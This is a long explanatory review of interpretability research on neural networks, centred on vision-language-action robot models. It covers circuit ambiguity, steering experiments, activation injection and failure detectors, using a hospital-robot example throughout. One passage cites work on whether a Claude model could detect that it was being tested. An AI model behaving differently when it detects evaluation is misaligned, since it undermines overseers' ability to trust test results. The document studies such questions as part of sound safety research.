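Hadad and colleagues use a toy network that shows how conflicting explanations can all be faithful. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six units. XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match. The units compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

and the output is the XOR of all six. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the output always equals x₂.

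Let x₁ mean "gripper closed" and x₂ mean "person nearby", and let an output of 1 stop the robot. Of the 64 possible subsets of the units, 16 give the right output on every input when the other units are set to 0. Five of these subsets fail if any unit or group of units is removed: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. So one explanation is that the network passes the person signal through unchanged. Another is that it compares the person signal with the gripper signal and then cancels out the gripper signal. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, and both pass the removal test, because removing either circuit leaves units that always output 0.

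The choice between these explanations matters if part of the network changes. If v₂ gets stuck at 0, the whole network computes x₁ ⊕ x₂, and a robot with a closed gripper no longer stops for a person. An engineer could not predict this from the simplest explanation, v₁ alone, and would need to know about all the units, including the ones that normally cancel.

This also happens outside toy examples. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that different methods of circuit analysis can yield distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model. Adding criteria does not necessarily help. In *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, Niels and Iván examined an influential set of formal definitions and found circuits that were faithful, complete and minimal, yet contained smaller circuits that also met all three criteria.

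More varied tests can remove some of the ambiguity. Simas gives the example of a controller with two hazard sensors that brakes at 00, steers at 01 and continues at 10 and 11. If only 00 and 11 occur, either sensor alone explains every decision. Once the mixed readings also occur, both sensors are necessary. Simas proves that if every combination of inputs is possible, exactly one smallest set of inputs determines the decisions. So moving the saline to other hooks would help to show whether the robot responds to the bag or its position. But the guarantee covers only which inputs matter. In the XOR network, the test already included all four input combinations, and five irreducible circuits remained.

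### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even a network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, too many to test one by one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* whether better algorithms could avoid this search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks like the feed-forward steps in a transformer.

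| Problem | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most k neurons that gives the network's output on its own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Decide whether the output survives the loss of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a faithful circuit and one neuron that it cannot lose | polynomial time | open |

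A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly (here, by running the circuit), but unless P equals NP, no algorithm finds answers for every network in time that grows only as a power of the network's size. For coNP-complete problems, a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly instead. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means searching through all possible inputs.

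The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. The last problem in the table is easy because it doesn't require a small circuit. One can order the neurons in any way and test circuits made of the first k. Keeping all the neurons gives the right output. If keeping none gives a wrong one, then somewhere in between, adding one neuron makes the output right. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point, in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit is faithful on that input and contains one neuron that it needs, but it may also contain many that it doesn't.

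Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding methods work as well as they do because they in effect solve this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits they find are often larger than necessary and fail on inputs outside the test set.

These are worst-case results, and some networks may have structure that makes the search easy, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this for real trained networks. The one-input problems can also be translated into satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, which existing programs solve reasonably well in practice. Deciding whether a behaviour survives the loss of neurons is feasible if the set of neurons is small. Checking whether a decision can do without one input is coNP-complete in general, but in Simas's work the digit classifier's tree structure made it practical. The hardness results therefore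 rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit, but it may still be possible to explain particular networks well, especially ones trained to have helpful structure.

### Full reverse engineering or partial knowledge

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these results. Some still want to reverse engineer whole models. Lindsey and colleagues state this as their goal and compare their tools to early microscopes, which revealed cells long before anyone understood them. One reason to want a full account is a plan that Marks calls "enumerative safety," in which researchers would list everything a model represents and computes, then check that nothing on the list is dangerous. The list would have to be complete, because a partial one could leave out something dangerous.

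Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer has this as its main aim. Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they would put less effort into basic SAE research. Their reasons included the harmful-intent study and other groups' disappointing results on related tasks, and they were no longer sure that a model contains a definite set of "true concepts" to find. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, extends the change to all of the team's research. It recommends choosing a measurable task connected to a real safety problem, trying simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and developing complicated ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested, in which simple changes to the activations worked better than more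 complex methods.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safeguards. He also saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. This matters for formal verification, where one unexamined exception can invalidate a proof. However, the team has not abandoned SAEs, and Google DeepMind released the large *Gemma Scope 2* collection in 2025.

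A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance. Before they had their theories, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how those theories would change the world. This is a reasonable argument for funding some open-ended work, but it does not show that full reverse engineering will succeed.

Work towards complete explanations has continued in 2026, including Anthropic's attempt to account for every link in a tiny language model and Goodfire's method of splitting up a model's weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the field's aim as explaining how a model transforms and combines information across its layers to produce behaviour. Hadad and colleagues have started to replace sampled tests of circuits with proofs, so far on fairly small vision networks.

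Marks takes a position between the two, arguing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. It would be most valuable where no available data can separate the mechanism people want from one they do not want. The hospital robot could be such a case, if every recording shows the saline on the same hook. Marks and colleagues had worked on a similar case, a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They used interpretable features to remove the influence of gender without any examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks became less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems. For the robot, there is no equally simple way to delete a shelf position from a camera image.

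## Reading and steering single features in robot models

Nearly all of these methods come from research on language models, and they only partly transfer to robots. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists seven properties of language models that the methods rely on. These include a single residual stream, layers that all have the same form, one pass through the network per output, a single table for converting activations into words, and a known correct word to check the output against. Depending on its design, a VLA lacks between two and six of the seven. The methods still run on a VLA and return plausible numbers, but those numbers don't mean the same thing as they do for a language model.

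π0.5 gives an example. It has two residual streams, one in its vision-language model and one in its action expert, and the expert runs ten times for each chunk of actions. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained an SAE on the output of the vision-language model's last layer and got a list of features, as they did at other layers. But when they steered the robot with features from that layer, the gripper's path did not change at all. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, explain that π0.5 discards this output once it has stored the numbers that the action expert will read. Nothing the SAE found there could affect the robot.

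Features are also harder to name in robot models than in language models. In a language model, researchers can convert a feature's direction into words or collect the texts that activate it, but they cannot read a list of joint angles in the same way. The effects of interventions are harder to interpret too. When an intervention made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", the effect was obvious. If a gripper target shifts by two millimetres, the change might be noise or might lead the robot to drop a bag, and researchers have to run the robot, usually many times, to find out.

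The closed loop adds a further difficulty, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically. A language model might represent "French rather than English" as one fixed direction. In a robot model, the direction that means "lift the bag higher" generally depends on the state of the robot and its surroundings, because raising the gripper by 5 cm lifts the bag only if the gripper is holding it. The paper proves that, for a broad class of machines, some representation would allow a simple linear readout of what a planned movement will do. The proof does not show that training produces such a representation.

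### Steering an arm with six neurons

Grant and colleagues replaced a whole recorded computation in π0.5, whereas most steering experiments change one feature or a handful. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with individual neurons. A feed-forward step multiplies each neuron's activation fᵢ by a fixed list of weights wᵢ, called its value vector, and adds up the results:

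feedforward(x) = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

A value vector has the same length as the vectors that the language model converts into words at its last layer, so applying that conversion to a value vector shows which words score highest for it. For one value vector in π0, these include "tough", "strength" and "strongest". Patterns like this were about as common in π0 as in the vision-language model it was built from, although π0 was then trained only to predict actions.

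The team used these words to make a UR5 robot arm carry a toy lower:

1. They fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, on 75 recordings of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket. The arm carried the penguin low in 25 recordings, at medium height in 25 and high in 25, always with the instruction "place penguin in basket".
2. They listed the ten words that each value vector favoured most, and picked the six vectors whose lists contained "low" most often. One list consisted entirely of forms of "low", while another also included "high".
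3. Whenever the model ran, they set the activations of those six neurons to 10, whatever the cameras showed. If a neuron's activation would have been 0.5, this added another 9.5 times its value vector to the residual stream.
4. The later layers worked from the altered stream, so the model chose different action tokens. These decoded into a chunk of ten joint and gripper positions.
5. The arm moved, the cameras recorded a slightly different scene, and the model ran again with the six neurons still at 10.
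6. The team recorded the gripper's greatest height in each of ten rollouts.

The "low" neurons gave the lowest paths of any condition. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than these neurons did. Setting six random neurons to 10 changed little, so the choice of neurons mattered. But six "high" neurons also barely changed the path. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal path as high.

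Their speed test on the same arm was less direct, because they ran the steered and unsteered versions on the same camera images but let the arm execute only the unsteered actions. Steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest proposed movements, but the test did not show how a slowed arm would have completed the task. In simulation, they executed the steered actions. Across ten LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's gripper moved 27.73% further on average when they steered the "fast" neurons than when they steered the "slow" ones.

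Later tests suggest that the words associated with a neuron are an unreliable guide to the effect of steering it. Jin and colleagues tried the method on a real robot running π0.5, steering neurons for "red" and "yellow" when the robot could approach either red or yellow chips. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

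### Steering towards a measured target

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from measured behaviour instead of words. They take rollouts in which they know some quantity, such as how high the robot lifted an object, and fit a linear probe for it, which they call an observer:

estimate = w · x + b,

where x is the average of one layer's activations over all tokens, and w and b come from the fit. If the estimate exceeds a ceiling c, a controller adds

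u = (c − estimate) w / ‖w‖²

to the activations. The dot product of w with u is exactly c − estimate, so the new estimate equals c, and no smaller change would achieve this. If the observer predicts a lift of 14 cm and the ceiling is 10 cm, the controller changes the activations just enough to lower the prediction by 4 cm. If the estimate is already within the limits, it adds nothing. All this lengthens each run of the model by about 1%.

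Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted observers to OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. All four models contained linearly readable information about the robot's state and actions. The observers accounted for 81% to nearly 100% of the variance in the gripper's position, but were less accurate for the movements the models were about to command. In an earlier version of the work, the team had reported that OpenVLA's action features were hard to separate linearly, so conclusions about particular models may still change.

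They then steered π0.5 towards preferred choices and compared the results with two alternatives, changing the instruction and Häon's value vectors:

| Preferred choice | Unmodified | Instruction | Value vectors | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by the base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Mug of coffee by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
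| Glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The wine-bottle figures come from 100 rollouts per method, and the others come from 50 rollouts on a real robot. The controller did best in every row, while results for the value vectors ranged from very good to worse than no intervention.

In the mug experiment, the controller is guaranteed to bring the observer's estimate into the target range, but the link from that estimate to the arm is only statistical. In 26% of rollouts, the robot still took the mug by the rim and put a finger in the coffee. Even 50 safe choices out of 50 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 6%, assuming that later scenes resemble the tested ones. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

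Simple geometric limits may not require changing the network. When the team required the robot to lift objects no higher than 10 cm, or at least 20 cm, clipping the commanded movements worked well, though the lower limit needed a 4 cm margin. Clipping cannot make a robot choose a banana over a fork, so steering is more useful for choices like the hospital's between two bags.

### General and memorised features

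Both of these approaches require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, whereas SAEs produce candidate features without that decision. Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a collection of recordings of a real arm in many places. They inspected 120 features by hand and found that 95 matched a recognisable event or scene.

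Many of those matches were very specific. The team called a feature memorised if it stayed active through one recording or a few similar ones, and general if it responded to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many recordings. To sort thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand for each dataset and fitted a formula to the labels. For LIBERO it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89n + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

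where σ converts any number into a probability. Here c is the share of recordings in which the feature is ever active. The other quantities are averages over those recordings: n is how many times the feature switches on, a is its peak activation, and r is how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the recording.

The formulas classified 97.4% of the features in π0.5's vision-language model as memorised after training on LIBERO, and 89.2% after training on DROID. For OpenVLA the figure was 99.6%. These shares are probably too high. One LIBERO feature is active near the start of 73% of the recordings, apparently because the arm is in its home position, but the formula gives it a probability of only about 0.27 of being general because it switches on just once per recording. Even a feature that switched on once in every recording would score below 0.5 unless its peak activation was close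 to 1, and the home-position feature averages 0.04.

Swann and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between datasets, where more varied training data is associated with more general features. This is plausible, but each dataset has its own fitted formula, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics and divides general features into reactive ones, which describe the current situation, and predictive ones, which give evidence about what comes next.

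Steering supported the labels of two general features in π0.5. One is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Swann and colleagues added this feature's direction to the activations in three simulated tasks, and each time the robot approached the object and hovered above it without picking it up. The other feature is active while the robot carries something. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the robot pushed a basket out of the way. However, steering many other features with equally clear patterns had little effect on the robot or affected it unpredictably.

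### Features tied to events in the motion

A clear pattern is thus not enough to identify the features that matter, and testing every feature would take many rollouts. Jin and colleagues used the robot's motion to choose candidates. A program picks key moments in the gripper's path so that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. It groups similar moments from different rollouts, such as grasps or releases, and ranks each SAE feature by how sharply its activation spikes, rises or falls at those moments. The team then set one feature at a time to zero and ran the robot.

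They removed only the chosen feature's contribution and kept everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. This precaution was necessary because replacing OpenVLA's layer 16 activations with the SAE's full reconstruction cut success on LIBERO from 68% to zero, even though the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. A small error can change a token's value, and the resulting mistakes build up over a rollout. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95% of the time with reconstructed activations.

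Removing single features had very different effects in different parts of the models:

| Place | No removal | Event-linked features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity predicted the feature's importance better than the strength of that activity did. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked or highly active feature stopped the robot from completing the task. This shows that the robot needs those features, but we can infer little from it about what each one is for.

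A further test makes it less likely that the features are specific to one task. The team chose features from events in one task and suppressed them in another. Success fell by about the same amount in both tasks, by 17.3 and 17.8 percentage points for OpenVLA and by 26.9 and 24.0 for the action expert. The features therefore seem to serve movements that many tasks share.

The team also compared partly suppressing an SAE feature with pushing the activations equally far in other directions. In the action expert's last layer, suppressing the SAE feature lowered the success rate from 99% to 77%. Pushing along a direction from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, lowered it to 79.5%, and pushing along one chosen from 64 random directions lowered it to 89%. Much of the drop may therefore come from disturbing the layer in any direction, rather than from suppressing that particular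 feature.

Strengthening a feature can change how the robot moves without making it fail. In two bowl-placing tasks, multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 raised the average lift by 6.1 cm in one task and 7.2 cm in the other, and every trial succeeded. But the feature behind the 6.1 cm increase came from the randomly chosen comparison group, so the ranking had not identified it as important. Jin and colleagues regard choosing the feature and strength for a desired change as an open problem. They limited the strengths they used on their real robot because stronger edits could have caused large, dangerous movements.

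### What successful steering proves

A good steering experiment shows that changing a feature changes what the robot does in the situations tested. It has to include similar edits to random features or directions for comparison, because any disturbance can change a large network's output. Häon used six random neurons for this comparison.

Such an effect does not show that the feature is the robot's reason for acting as it normally does. Suppose the hospital robot's network gives each bag the score

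3 × (hangs on the usual hook) + 1 × (label says saline)

and takes the bag with the highest score. The saline, on its usual hook, scores 4, and the potassium chloride on the next hook scores 0. If researchers add 5 to the "label says saline" signal for the potassium chloride, the robot takes that bag instead. The steering has worked, and the signal really does affect the choice. But if they delete the label signal altogether, the saline still wins by 3 to 0, because the hook is enough to decide. And if someone swaps the two bags, the potassium chloride wins by 3 to 1. The steering experiment would have given the hospital no warning of this.

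A feature can also be necessary for a movement but not sufficient to produce it. When Jin's team set one of their features to zero, π0.5 failed to put a bowl on a stove in all 30 trials. Multiplying the feature by 1.5 raised the bowl about 0.9 cm higher than usual, and doubling it added only 0.6 cm. When the team gave the robot an unrelated instruction, strengthening the feature did not increase the lift. They write that their removal experiments "do not establish that the feature alone produces its assigned behavior".

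A robot model may use a feature even if removing it has little effect. Removing single features from π0.5's vision-language model lowered average success by less than 3 percentage points at every layer tested. Removing 16 random features at once from its first layer cut success on one group of LIBERO tasks from 97.8% to 8%. Several features probably carry overlapping information, so the robot can manage without any one of them. An engineer who deleted a single feature to stop the robot from reaching for potassium chloride would still have to check whether the remaining features could make it do so.

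## What robot models do with instructions and scenes

The hospital needs to know whether its robot reaches the saline by responding to the request and the bag, or by repeating a motion towards the place where saline hung during training. Steering one feature cannot show which, because each object is usually in the same place in the training recordings, so a feature that seems to represent the object may represent the place. Grant and colleagues therefore replaced much larger pieces of the computation. They studied five VLAs and one small model without language in more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated.

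### Replaying one task inside another

In the π0.5 experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers recorded the activations of the action expert's last two layers, at all 50 action positions, while the robot completed task A. Then they ran task B, with its own scene and instruction, and at each step replaced the activations at the same layers and positions with the recorded ones. They call this activation injection. A policy that represented its task as "pick up the cup" might still move toward the cup in the new scene, while one that stored a path would follow the old path.

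To score the result, they compared each injected action a with the action aᴬ from the recorded rollout and the action aᴮ from an ordinary rollout of task B:

Δ = cos(a, aᴬ) − cos(a, aᴮ).

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so a positive Δ means the robot is moving more like task A. The override rate is the share of comparisons with a positive Δ. The headline rates leave out ties, where Δ is within 0.05 of zero.

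| Model | Parameters | Success at task B | Override, ties left out | Override, ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Injection ruined task B in every VLA, but only some of them reliably performed task A instead. Ties matter most for X-VLA, where they make up 60% of the comparisons, but they do not explain the fall for GR00T, which has few. The 6.7% figure is based on a different measure, gripper velocity, and on fewer episodes. ACT, the model without language, was meant as a control, but the injection did not change its actions at all, so its result is uninformative here.

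SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments. Injecting into its action expert gave 78.6%, and the robot reached for the wrong places. Injecting into its vision-language model gave 25.6%, and the robot mostly stalled. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate. But in this model their software could replace only the feed-forward output, not the whole residual stream, so some of the original computation remained. This weaker intervention may account for part of the difference.

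The very high rate for π0.5 is also partly due to the method. Its action expert has 18 layers, and after the last two only the output step remains. Grant and colleagues report that if the injected run also starts from the recorded random noise, the model outputs exactly the recorded action. A program that ignored the network and replayed the old motor commands would override task B just as well. The content of the recording does matter, because random activations of the same size gave an override rate of about 50%, which is chance. But the experiment mainly shows that the last layers encode a movement rather than a description of an object. It doesn't show how the earlier layers determine that movement.

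For the same reason, it is not surprising that the override rate stayed at 54 out of 54 with 168 fine-tuning recordings instead of 1,693. The measure is also fairly loose, since shuffling the recorded steps still gave 87% in one test.

### Moving the object on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e industrial robot arm after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 recordings of seven tabletop tasks. The model succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts without injected activations. They then swapped activations between the task of stacking a grey block on a blue one and the task of putting a soft toy in a bowl.

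When the block-stacking activations were injected, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 rollouts, although the instruction was to move the toy. When the instruction was to stack the blocks and the toy-moving activations were injected, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 rollouts. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it and then did something else. The arm performed the wrong task in none of the 49 rollouts without injection and in one of the 48 with random activations.

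They next moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 rollouts the injected arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper once, usually on empty air, and released. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. Here the injection did reuse the recorded noise, so the arm was executing the recorded commands and had to go to the recorded position.

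The comparison run, without injection, better shows the robot's ordinary behaviour. Given the instruction for the same task, the policy reached for the object in its new position. So this π0.5 used the current scene to decide where to go, at least for shifts of that size.

Other tests of unmodified policies suggest that this ability is limited. When LIBERO-PRO moved objects in simulation, π0.5's success fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one long task, Grant and colleagues found a block of 25 starting layouts on which π0.5 failed every time, although in the two neighbouring blocks of 25 it succeeded on 23 and 20. X-VLA also failed on all 25 layouts in the first block, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 23 of them.

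In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) painted over the target object with background in the camera images, and π0.5's average success fell by 76 percentage points. A policy that replayed a stored path would not need to see the object, so this result does not fit pure replay. The evidence as a whole fits a policy that uses visual information about the object but has learned to reach it only in a narrow range of positions.

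### An instruction that the network represents but hardly uses

A linear probe on the late layers of each of the five VLAs can tell with over 99% accuracy which kind of instruction the model received. The robot's movements may still depend very little on it. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, s for the scene and t for the instruction, each either 1 or −1, and the arm moves sideways by

9.9s + 0.1t centimetres.

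If every training recording pairs a scene with its own instruction, s always equals t, and the arm moves 10 cm one way or the other. The formula 5s + 5t would give the same movements and the same loss as the first formula, so training does not favor either one. A probe can read t perfectly under both. But if a user gives the other instruction in the same scene, the first formula reduces the movement only from 10 cm to 9.8 cm, while the second reduces it to zero.

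If so, instructions should matter more when one scene allows several tasks. Grant and colleagues tested this prediction by replacing the instruction with an empty one. In LIBERO's Object tasks, the scene gives strong clues about what to pick up, while its Goal tasks all share a single scene.

| Model | Object: correct instruction | Object: empty | Goal: correct instruction | Goal: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
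| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

The prediction holds for the four models with both results, but the models differ greatly on the Object tasks. An earlier version of Grant and colleagues' work, based on three models, concluded that vision "completely dominates language" and that robots did as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one. The newer figures do not support so strong a claim.

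In π0.5, the instruction also seems to reach the actions indirectly. Shi and colleagues blocked attention between different parts of the model. Success on the Goal tasks stayed at 96.5%, almost the same as normal, when they stopped the action expert from reading the text, but fell to 11.5% when they stopped the text and image tokens from exchanging information earlier on. Apparently the instruction first alters the image tokens, and the action expert then reads it from there. Language therefore looks essential on these tasks, although Shi and colleagues conclude that it has a limited role in π0.5. In OpenVLA, by contrast, blocking the actions from reading the prompt cut success to zero on all four groups of tasks.

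Another experiment by Grant and colleagues is evidence that the instruction causally affects the robot's behavior. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added one direction, computed from the correct instruction, to an early layer of π0.5's vision-language model. The robot then completed the intended Goal task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 12 with the filler alone and 6 with a random direction. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers did not test whether such an edit can override a competing instruction.

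A robot model can select a familiar task without understanding the instruction. When the instruction was "do not" followed by the task, π0.5 completed the task anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts. Changing only the name of the object made no significant difference to where its gripper ended up. When Shi and colleagues made such edits, replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" cut success from 75% to 30%, but other replacements had little effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react strongly to empty instructions and to words for directions, but comparatively little to rephrasing or to the names of absent objects. Most of these results are consistent with the interpretation that a trained instruction works as a label for a trained task, and that its individual words matter less.

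### How a good reconstruction can stop the robot

The same study suggests caution in using SAEs to explain these models, because an SAE can reconstruct activations with little error and still make the robot fail. π0.5 represents its 50 upcoming actions as 50 separate vectors. Grant and colleagues trained one kind of SAE on each vector separately and another on the average of all 50. They then ran the robot with the SAE's output in place of the original activations. The success rate fell from 89.9% to 81.3% with the SAEs trained on separate vectors and to 3.3% with those trained on the average, even though the reconstruction error of the latter was at most 5% of the variance.

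The averaged SAE can have a low error because it only has to reproduce the average. Suppose three successive actions should leave the gripper open, leave it open and then close it, and the network represents them as −1, −1 and 1. Their average is −1/3. An SAE can reproduce that number perfectly, but writing it back gives −1/3 for all three actions, and the gripper never closes. Averaging removes the order of the movements before the SAE receives its input, so the SAE's error score does not include that loss.

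Averaging was just as damaging in OpenVLA-OFT, where success fell to 7%, but SmolVLA and GR00T did about as well with or without it. X-VLA did better with averaging, at 80% compared with 51%. When the researchers instead kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edits, the collapse disappeared in the three models they tested, which did not include π0.5. An engineer therefore cannot assume that an SAE procedure that works on one robot model will preserve the behaviour of another.

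### Predicting failure from the activations

A model's activations may give a warning that a rollout is going wrong, even without a full explanation of the model. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to estimate whether a rollout is failing, using the final-layer activations of a VLA. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which needs no recordings of failures, measures how far the activations are from those on the fine-tuning data and whether successive chunks of actions agree where they overlap. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla found that the best internal sign of failure in π0.5 was the confidence of a probe for the direction of movement.

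A warning is useful only if it comes while the robot can still recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, estimated when OpenVLA can no longer do so. They reset the simulator to saved moments in failed rollouts and let the policy try again from each one. The point of no return is the moment after which at most about 10% of these new attempts succeed. A simple classifier then estimated the chance of failure from SAE features averaged over the last 40 steps.

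| Alarm threshold | Successful rollouts with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Before the point of no return, a randomly chosen failure ranked above a randomly chosen success 71% of the time. Some of that may come from recognising the task, because OpenVLA succeeded 12% of the time on one task and 80% on another. But individual features pointed to recognisable problems. Of the 30 rollouts in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, and in many of them the robot hovered almost motionless beside a pot.

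In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a failure detector only on the part of each failed rollout before the mistake. The detector adds 0.12 milliseconds each time the model runs. Their main score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging rollouts at random from the start would score 20%. On a real robot, the detector scored 47.6% on tasks it had trained on but only 25.8% on a new task.

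They also chose alarm thresholds with a statistical guarantee that false alarms and missed failures would stay below set limits. On familiar tasks, the method produced no guarantee in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, and the limits held in all the others. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40–86% of the guaranteed runs, depending on its value. The guarantee assumes that new rollouts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and a new task breaks that assumption.

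Even a valid guarantee needs care when failures are rare. If a fraction f of rollouts fail, and the detector catches a fraction c of the failures and raises a false alarm in a fraction a of the successes, then

P(failure, given an alarm) = fc / (fc + (1 − f)a).

With f = 5%, c = 60% and a = 15%, only about 17% of alarms would precede a real failure, so roughly five of every six would interrupt a robot that was about to succeed.

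### Measuring which parts of the image matter

Another approach checks whether a policy depends on parts of the image that should be irrelevant. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur random patches of π0.5's camera images in 100 patterns and record how much the predicted action changes each time. A patch's score is the average squared change over the patterns that blur it. They then calculate what share of the highest-scoring patches lies in irrelevant regions, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects.

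Across 41 simulated tasks, policies succeeded less often when this share was high. The correlation was −0.77, so the share accounts for about 59% of the variance in success. This was the best result from five ways of choosing the top patches. The model had trained on 18 of the tasks but not the other 23, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. One measurement takes 5.18 seconds, while a normal run of the model takes 0.079 seconds, so the method is too slow to use during operation. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as formal guarantees.

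The method would also miss the hospital's main worry. It treats both the task's objects and the structures that support them, such as tables and racks, as relevant, so a robot that ignored the label and relied on the hook could get an excellent score.

### What the hospital's engineer could conclude

The store room resembles the Goal tasks because one view contains many things the nurse might want. The engineer could reasonably expect the request to affect what the robot does, and could confirm this by sending an empty request. That test would not show that the robot links "saline" to the bag rather than to the hook where the bag usually hangs.

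To tell the two apart, the engineer would have to move the bags, swap the saline and the potassium chloride, and request out-of-stock items. If the robot chose correctly in all of 300 independent trials, the engineer could say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 1% of the time in arrangements like those tested. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 error-free trials.

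A failure detector could catch some of the remaining mistakes, but the engineer would need to measure how often it catches the robot smoothly grasping the wrong bag. The network's internal activity during that mistake may be quite different from its activity when the robot hovers beside a pot.

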